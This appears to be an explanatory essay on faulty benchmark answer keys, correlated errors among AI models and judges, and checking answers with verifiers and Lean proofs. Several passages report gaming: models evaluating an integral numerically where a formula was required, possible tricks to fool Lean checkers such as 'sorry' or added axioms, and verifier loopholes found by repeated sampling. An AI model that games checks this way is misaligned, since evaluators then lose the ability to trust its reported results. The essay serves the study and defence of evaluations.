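One revised question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects parts of it. The question was what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors introduce small numerical differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, as the theory implies. The original answer is arguably correct for real hardware, so even this correction involved a judgment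 about what the question meant.

Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after revision. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers for four of these models. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or recorded answer changed.

| | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
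| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The gain on the full set is roughly a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had changed. Before revision, the changed questions looked much harder than the rest. Afterwards, all seven models scored higher on them than on the full set. We would expect this if many of the changed questions had passed the difficulty filter because their keys were wrong.

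The ranking on the full set stayed the same except for one broken tie, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

Some of the improvement may come from how the revision was done. Clearer wording can make a question easier. Models also helped find faulty items and proposed corrections, although experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof. A question that every model failed was more likely to be rechecked than one on which the models gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the process was better at finding errors that had lowered scores than errors that had raised them.

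### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model must change the code to fix each problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, which serve as the answer key. The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

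By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
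- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, though the 362 unaudited problems may contain more flaws. If a model could not pass any of those 82 without inside knowledge, its highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the record at the time.

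GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on public code had raised $m$. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the six-month improvement in the best score.

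OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones. This may be partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which was the fault human reviewers named most often in 9.4% of the tasks. A faulty key can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and the two effects may partly cancel out in the average.

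### Keeping only the items that models answer correctly

A maker could apply the opposite filter, keeping only items on which a capable model agrees with the key, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their word problems. This filter removes errors well. With the 1,000 items above and a model that is right 95% of the time, it keeps about 900 correctly recorded items and at most two or three wrong ones.

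The problem is that the filter removes the items the maker most wanted, those that current models cannot solve. Suppose the filtering model can solve only 30% of the items. Of the 950 items with correctly recorded answers, the filter keeps 285 and discards 665. The filtering model then scores 100% on the remaining items by construction. A stronger model that could solve 60% of the original items will probably solve nearly all of the 285, so a real difference of 30 points almost disappears.

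The wrong answers that survive filtering are also the most damaging, because the filtering model makes the same mistakes as the key. There may be many of them if that model also wrote the key. A stronger model that avoids these mistakes loses points for doing so.

A more cautious benchmark maker can use disagreement to decide which items people should inspect, without discarding any automatically. This keeps the hard items, if the people can tell which answer is right.

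### Benchmarks on which a perfect score is possible

Researchers often retire a benchmark when the best models reach 90% or 95%, assuming that most of the remaining failures come from errors in the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue that real model errors can go unnoticed among these failures. They propose "platinum" benchmarks, with so few errors and ambiguities that a perfect score is possible and any failure is a model error.

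They made platinum versions of parts of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, 77% of the models' apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. On GSM8K it was 48%, close to the half in the worked example.

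The other errors were real mistakes by the models, and anyone who blamed every remaining failure on the answer key would have missed them. In one problem, a school trip needed exactly 737 buses. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the division correctly, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". When the researchers generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

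SWE-Bench Pro shows that near-perfect scores are possible on long programming tasks too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a review that took 23 engineers 404 hours. When they corrected a task's instructions because of a confirmed fault, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text. They released the correction only if that fix passed the hidden tests. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. The review probably helped Opus 5 a little, since its failed runs were among those used to look for faulty tasks. Even so, a score of 99.4% means very few of the remaining tasks can still have tests that reject correct work.

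This kind of cleaning requires someone who can judge the disputed items, and on hard-to-judge tasks the inspectors may often be unable to decide. In Humanity's Last Exam, the 689 uncertain questions are more than a quarter of the total, even though experts wrote the exam to have clear answers. The cleaning also misses any question on which every model agrees with a wrong key, as Vendrow and colleagues point out, so the number of errors they found is a minimum.

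A constructed key needs less cleaning. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen benchmarks, three of which were sets of logic puzzles generated by a program. They checked 200 questions from each of these three and removed nine from one set and none from the other two.

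## Why agreement between models does not show that an answer is right

Cleaning a key by hand takes people who can settle disputed answers. When nobody can, the maker of a model-asserted key usually asks other models the same questions and keeps the items on which they agree. The reasoning is that a question has many wrong answers and only one right one, so models will rarely make the same mistake. This holds if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one model's mistake on an item doesn't make another model more likely to get it wrong.

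Suppose each model is right on 80% of a set of true-or-false questions. The odds that a single model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If mistakes are independent, each further model that gives the same answer multiplies the odds by 4, so the chance that $n$ agreeing models are right is

$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n + 0.2^n} = \frac{4^n}{4^n + 1}.$$

Suppose instead that 5% of the questions lead every model to the same wrong answer, and that the models' mistakes on the rest are independent. Each model is still right on 80% of all the questions. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is right in each case.

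| Models that all agree | Independent mistakes | 5% of questions mislead every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 80.2% |

When models share mistakes, requiring agreement from more than three models makes the answer key worse. Each extra model gets a few ordinary questions wrong, which removes those questions from the key, but the misleading questions always stay in because the models agree on the same wrong answer.

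### Separately written programs

Software testers reason in the same way when they compare a program with a second, separately written one. Weyuker recommended this method, which she and Davis described in 1981 as a pseudo-oracle. Murphy and Kaiser explain in *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs* that different outputs prove that at least one program has a defect, but both programs may give the same wrong output.

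Some engineers argued that a team could write two versions of a safety-critical program, run both on a huge number of test cases, and assume that the output was right whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this argument in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each program that passed 200 random tests on a million more, and compared its output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

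The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when precision is limited. More than one programmer checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute the faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Having programmers work separately does little to prevent shared mistakes on parts of a problem that most people would find difficult.

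The figure of 1,255 somewhat overstates the risk of relying on agreement. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs, and comparing those outputs would have caught the failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents from several companies, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. This mistake appeared in every language and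 with most of the agents.

When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs, average failures still fell from 387 per million tests to 131. The worst groups failed 419 times, apparently because two of their three members shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all five.

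### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Two models may agree often because both are usually right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option, counting only questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

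Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made mistakes that were more alike. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong option. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task with no such options.

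Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that compares two models' agreement with what their accuracy would lead us to expect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models agree if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on

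$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{3} \approx 0.653$$

of the answers. If they actually agree on 75%, then $\kappa_p$ is about 0.28, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. By this measure too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Wrong answers in the leaderboards' keys could explain part of that trend. If two good models both give the right answer to an item with a wrong key, they count as having made the same mistake. Such items make up a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves. I would therefore not give the trend much weight, though I doubt that wrong keys could account for a rate of 60%.

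Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Leaving the generator off the panel that checks its answer key therefore solves only part of the problem, because a similar model on the panel may approve the same mistakes.

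### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose $n$ judges' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

For $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

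$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when $r = 0$, but as only one when $r = 1$. As the panel grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$, so extra judges eventually add almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so

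$$m = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18,$$

and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. An answer key made from the unanimous answers would thus leave out two thirds of the pairs and still be wrong on about 9% of the rest. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%, and the best judge beat the panel on two similar datasets. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the right answers.

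People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the models' errors were probably defensible readings. However, Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

The formula uses only correlations between pairs of judges, which do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on as many as a quarter of the questions, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

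Chen also found that shared failure depends on the format of the question. For each multiple-choice question in one science set, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Models that all fail a free-response question may still give different wrong answers, and a benchmark maker who requires the models to agree unanimously would then discard the question.

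Asking one model the same question many times, as BenchMaker does, is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed data in which 53 people had each put questions to models 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In a small follow-up, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. These models are old now, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys, but high consistency clearly did not guarantee a right answer.

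### Detecting shared mistakes without knowing the answers

All of these studies counted shared mistakes by comparing models' answers with a trusted key, which is exactly what the maker of a hard-to-judge benchmark lacks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much anyone can learn without one. They studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

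$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. Because of this tenfold difference, the models' individual error rates are not enough to determine how often both will accept a false claim.

Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without an answer key. Suppose both models accept the claim that 61 is larger than 72, and also accept the claim that it is smaller. Exactly one of these claims is false, so both models have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

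Suppose two models both accept the claim "larger" and reject the opposite claim, "smaller". Their verdicts are consistent, and would be the same whether both models were right or both were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot tell from unlabeled verdicts how often models make the same mistake. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn shared mistakes into shared correct answers without changing any recorded verdict. To estimate the rate of shared mistakes, an evaluator has to assume something about which claims are true or how errors arise. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement usually assume that models err independently, but whether they do is uncertain.

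Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% of it false.

A model's internal states might be more informative than its answers, since two models can reach the same output in different ways. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. After the researchers matched how often the probes and the models' answers classed claims as true, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers.

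The improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. The probes gave contradictory results less often, which left more of their shared mistakes undetectable. The researchers also needed claims with known answers to train the probes.

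They also trained a classifier to pick out shared mistakes among the claims that both probes accepted. Given one shared mistake and one true claim, it ranked the mistake as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 64% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone with a new, hard-to-judge task.

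### Making the checkers more different

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' study. It lowered the correlation between probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap, so reducing it modestly has little effect on how often both probes accept the same false claim.

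Chen's results are a little more encouraging for models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best one. But when Chen grouped three models without matching their accuracy, the majority answer scored 2 to 10 points lower on average than the best model in the group, because weaker models outvoted it.

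A benchmark maker could instead combine different kinds of checker. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts and write no reasoning. When one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the cutoffs for uncertainty were chosen in hindsight.

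Both kinds of judge read the same text, so this is not evidence against tools that supply new information, such as a calculator. A calculator removes arithmetic mistakes, but two models that misread a question in the same way will still calculate the same wrong number.

Giving models different sources addresses another cause of agreement. Two models that read the same mistaken news article will probably agree on the mistake, whereas models that read separately researched articles might not. The nearest precedent in software is an experiment described by Knight and Leveson, in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two independent specifications and compared them mathematically. The comparison exposed faults in the specifications before anyone wrote a program. However, the researchers then assumed that the programs would fail independently and did not measure how much the second specification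 had helped. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, all by the same author, and still found 21 related faults.

### Disagreement as a warning

Although agreement between models proves little, disagreement can reveal an error. If a question has only one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers have built systems on this principle. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

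Those systems could stop safely without anyone working out at that moment which program was right. Benchmark makers need to know which answer is right, and experts may not be able to tell them. Where experts can, they can use disagreement to choose which items to inspect. Checking for agreement can also reduce computation. Ding found that sampling a model only until its answers agreed would have used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

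Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two probes exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. In the other 60%, both probes accepted the same false claim, so comparing them gave no warning.

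## Checking answers by program and by formal proof

The defender's third premise is that evaluators can establish that answers are right without judging every item directly. Agreement between models cannot establish this, because the models may share a mistake. For some tasks, evaluators can instead use a verifier, a program that tests a proposed answer directly rather than comparing it with a key. A benchmark scored this way has no recorded answers that could be wrong, so its makers can include questions that nobody has answered yet.

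Verifiers are useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this property the generator-verifier gap. Examples include factoring large RSA numbers and many searches for mathematical objects.

### A matrix that nobody had found

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4, meaning four rows and four columns:

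$$H = \begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

To compare two rows, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The second and third rows give $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$, and a total of zero means that they agree exactly half the time. A single matrix multiplication tests every pair of rows at once. A matrix of order $n$ passes if

$$HH^{\mathsf T} = nI,$$

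where $H^{\mathsf T}$ is $H$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest multiple of 4 for which nobody had found one, according to *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI added the 668 case to its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in February 2026.

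A verifier for the problem has to check that the submission has 668 rows and 668 columns of plus and minus ones, and that for each of the 222,778 pairs of rows, the products of matching entries add up to zero. That takes about 149 million small multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. Finding the matrix by trial and error is hopeless, because there are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill in the grid.

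On 12 August 2026, three people working with Anthropic's model Claude announced Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of the other eleven missing orders below 2,000. They published a string of signs and a short program that assembles the matrices from it, but did not explain how they had found the matrices. Egan and colleagues could still confirm all twelve by multiplying them out. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues were annoyed by mathematics in which a social media post is more or less the whole result.

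Verifying an answer does not establish who found it, though. Epoch AI marked the problem in *FrontierMath* as solved by AI, but only provisionally, because that judgment relied on the team's own account. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which a model was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Even if the answers to such problems are certain, they are weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

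### Fifty open problems and their verifiers

FrontierMath: Open Problems grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians proposed them, and that even the least notable had to be at least ten years old and have been worked on by at least two independent teams. Every problem has its own verifier. Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, a kind of test that LegalBench's tax scorer would have failed.

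Some verifiers were still unreliable. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might not recognize correct solutions. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. Other verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. If a model quickly factored certain very large numbers, for example, it would probably have found a new general method, but a few successes would not prove that the method always works.

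Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, are probably unsolvable. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists, so no response to an unsolvable problem can pass. The impossible River Crossing puzzles had the same fault, but a short computer search could have found it. Nobody knows which of the 50 problems are unsolvable. Epoch AI does not report percentage scores, partly because it retires each problem once someone solves it.

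Correctness is also weak evidence of importance. The first problem that AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had tried it several times and planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers, and as of September OpenAI was the only buyer. A developer with a verifier can have a model propose answers and test them thousands of times. This does no harm if the verifier is sound, since a Hadamard matrix found this way is still valid. But the same procedure would find the loopholes in a weak verifier. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, warns in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that some verifiers may have such loopholes or test a weaker condition than the problem requires.

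### Matching a number without finding a formula

Wang and colleagues' HorizonMath benchmark has 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and are used for calibration. Most problems require an exact formula for a number that people can calculate only approximately. Others require an object with given properties, as the Hadamard problem does, or one that beats a published record.

One such number is an integral from a calculation in mathematical physics, equal to about 1.77425. A computer can work it out to a great many digits, but the paper it came from gave no formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

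$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits.

HorizonMath usually requires a match to 20 digits. A match is not a proof, and Wang and colleagues call the accepted formulas strong conjectures. But a coincidence is very unlikely. If a model tried a billion unrelated formulas, the chance that any would match would be roughly one in a hundred billion.

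A model is more likely to match the number without finding a formula, for example by having its code evaluate the integral numerically. The rules forbid this, and a language model checks whether each answer complies. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting gave 13 accepted answers and another 16 that matched numerically but were rejected by the checker. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the same model gave 50 such rejected answers. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the score also depends heavily on the checker's judgment of what counts as a formula.

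Those 13 accepted answers are the best result on HorizonMath, at 11.5%. Seven were for calibration problems and six for problems that had been open, and experts verified all six.

### What a proof assistant checks

Most open questions in mathematics are about whether something is true in infinitely many cases, which no single object can prove. Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis. The benchmark could have accepted a counterexample to it, but not a proof.

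Proof assistants can check general proofs too. In these programs, people or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a precise language. The benchmarks below use Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One such rule is that $Q$ follows from $P$ and "$P$ implies $Q$".

The kernel applies the same rules however long or difficult the proof is. In September 2026, Claude produced a 13-million-line computer-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, according to Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

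### OEIS Open

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used Lean to build a benchmark from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which includes many unproved conjectures. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 of these conjectures, used Google's Gemini model to select 500, and used a Gemini-based agent to translate them into Lean. They excluded eight for technical reasons, leaving 492.

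A 2025 conjecture is that when $1^2, 2^2, \dots, n^2$ are divided by $n$, the sum of the remainders never exceeds $(n^2-1)/2$. For $n = 5$, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. Testing one value of $n$ after another could disprove the conjecture but never prove it. A Claude model proved it for every $n$ in a run that cost \$86.

The tested model gets credit for proving either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are solvable too. The only unsolvable items would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

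A model that can write code might try to fool the checker instead of proving the theorem. It could add the conjecture as an axiom, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or use the placeholder `sorry`, which lets Lean accept a missing step. Adamczewski's system therefore takes only the proof text from the model's workspace and compiles it in a separate environment. In a third environment, a checker confirms that the proof proves the original statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, then runs it through Lean's kernel again. Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, the checker and the barriers between the environments.

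With a limit of \$50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Adamczewski then rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second checker. The second checker rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first had rejected only because it ran out of resources. Changing the checker therefore lowered Opus 4.8's score only slightly, to 144.

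The budget matters more. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of \$200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44%. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

These scores also depend on how well a model writes Lean. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on Epoch AI's editorial board, says that in many areas formalizing an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive path that seems to work.

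Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* used a more demanding selection of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of \$300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month.

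### When the formal statement is not the intended one

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the Lean statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement says what mathematicians meant.

Small conventions can change a claim's meaning when it is translated into Lean. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns zero if the result would be negative, so $3 - 5 = 0$. Suppose someone translates the claim that $(a - b) + b = a$ without allowing for this. A model can disprove the Lean version with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, because the left side comes to 5. The kernel will correctly accept the disproof, even though the intended claim is true in ordinary arithmetic.

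Ambiguous words cause subtler trouble. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed these and counted only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may not approach a single value as we count higher. For instance, the share of numbers with an even number of digits keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Mathematicians can then use the upper value or the lower one, or say that the set has no exact density. The system disproved the version of problem 741 that uses exact density and proved the version that uses upper density, while the version that uses lower density remained open.

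For problem 138, the system settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed, and the main problem remained open. For problem 26, it disproved a weaker claim than the original, which is a stronger result because it also disproves the original. All of these proofs were valid, so a benchmark that only counted accepted proofs would have treated them alike.

In OEIS Open, the proofs are certain, but a Gemini-based agent wrote the Lean statements, so they may not match the original conjectures. People reviewed the 44 conjectures that the earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski did no further checking and expects some of the 492 statements to be wrong. Wrong statements are probably easier to resolve than correct ones, which would inflate every model's score. Adamczewski argues that they are unlikely to favor one model much over another. This seems reasonable for comparing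 models, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know how many real conjectures a model can settle.

Reading formal statements is much less work than reading proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from noze, points out that OpenAI's August release came with 249 pages of manuscripts but listed only twelve main formal statements. A reader can find out what the Lean proofs establish by reading those twelve.

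### Tasks without a complete specification

Verifiers and proof assistants both need an exact description of what counts as a solution, which can be impossible to write even in mathematics. For example, *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents 29 open problems where the task is to find a natural rule that explains a pattern.

They illustrate the task with a solved example. There are five routes across a three-by-three grid that go only north or east and never dip below the diagonal. The polynomial

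$$1 + 2q + q^2 + q^3$$

says that a suitable rule must give one route the number 0, two routes the number 1, one route 2 and one route 3. Counting the whole squares between the route and the diagonal does this, and it also works for larger grids. But a program could hand out the same numbers arbitrarily and match the polynomial every time, without explaining anything.

Experts gave Cainelli and colleagues no formal criterion for separating natural rules from arbitrary ones, so even a Lean proof that a rule matches the polynomials for every grid size would not show that the rule solves the problem. A program therefore tests each submission, a language model then looks for arbitrary rules, and a mathematician has to make the final decision.

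Complete specifications are even rarer outside mathematics and code. A program can count the bullet points in a summary, but it cannot determine whether they cover what matters to the reader. Software falls in between, because tests can check particular behavior but can themselves be wrong, as in SWE-bench Verified.

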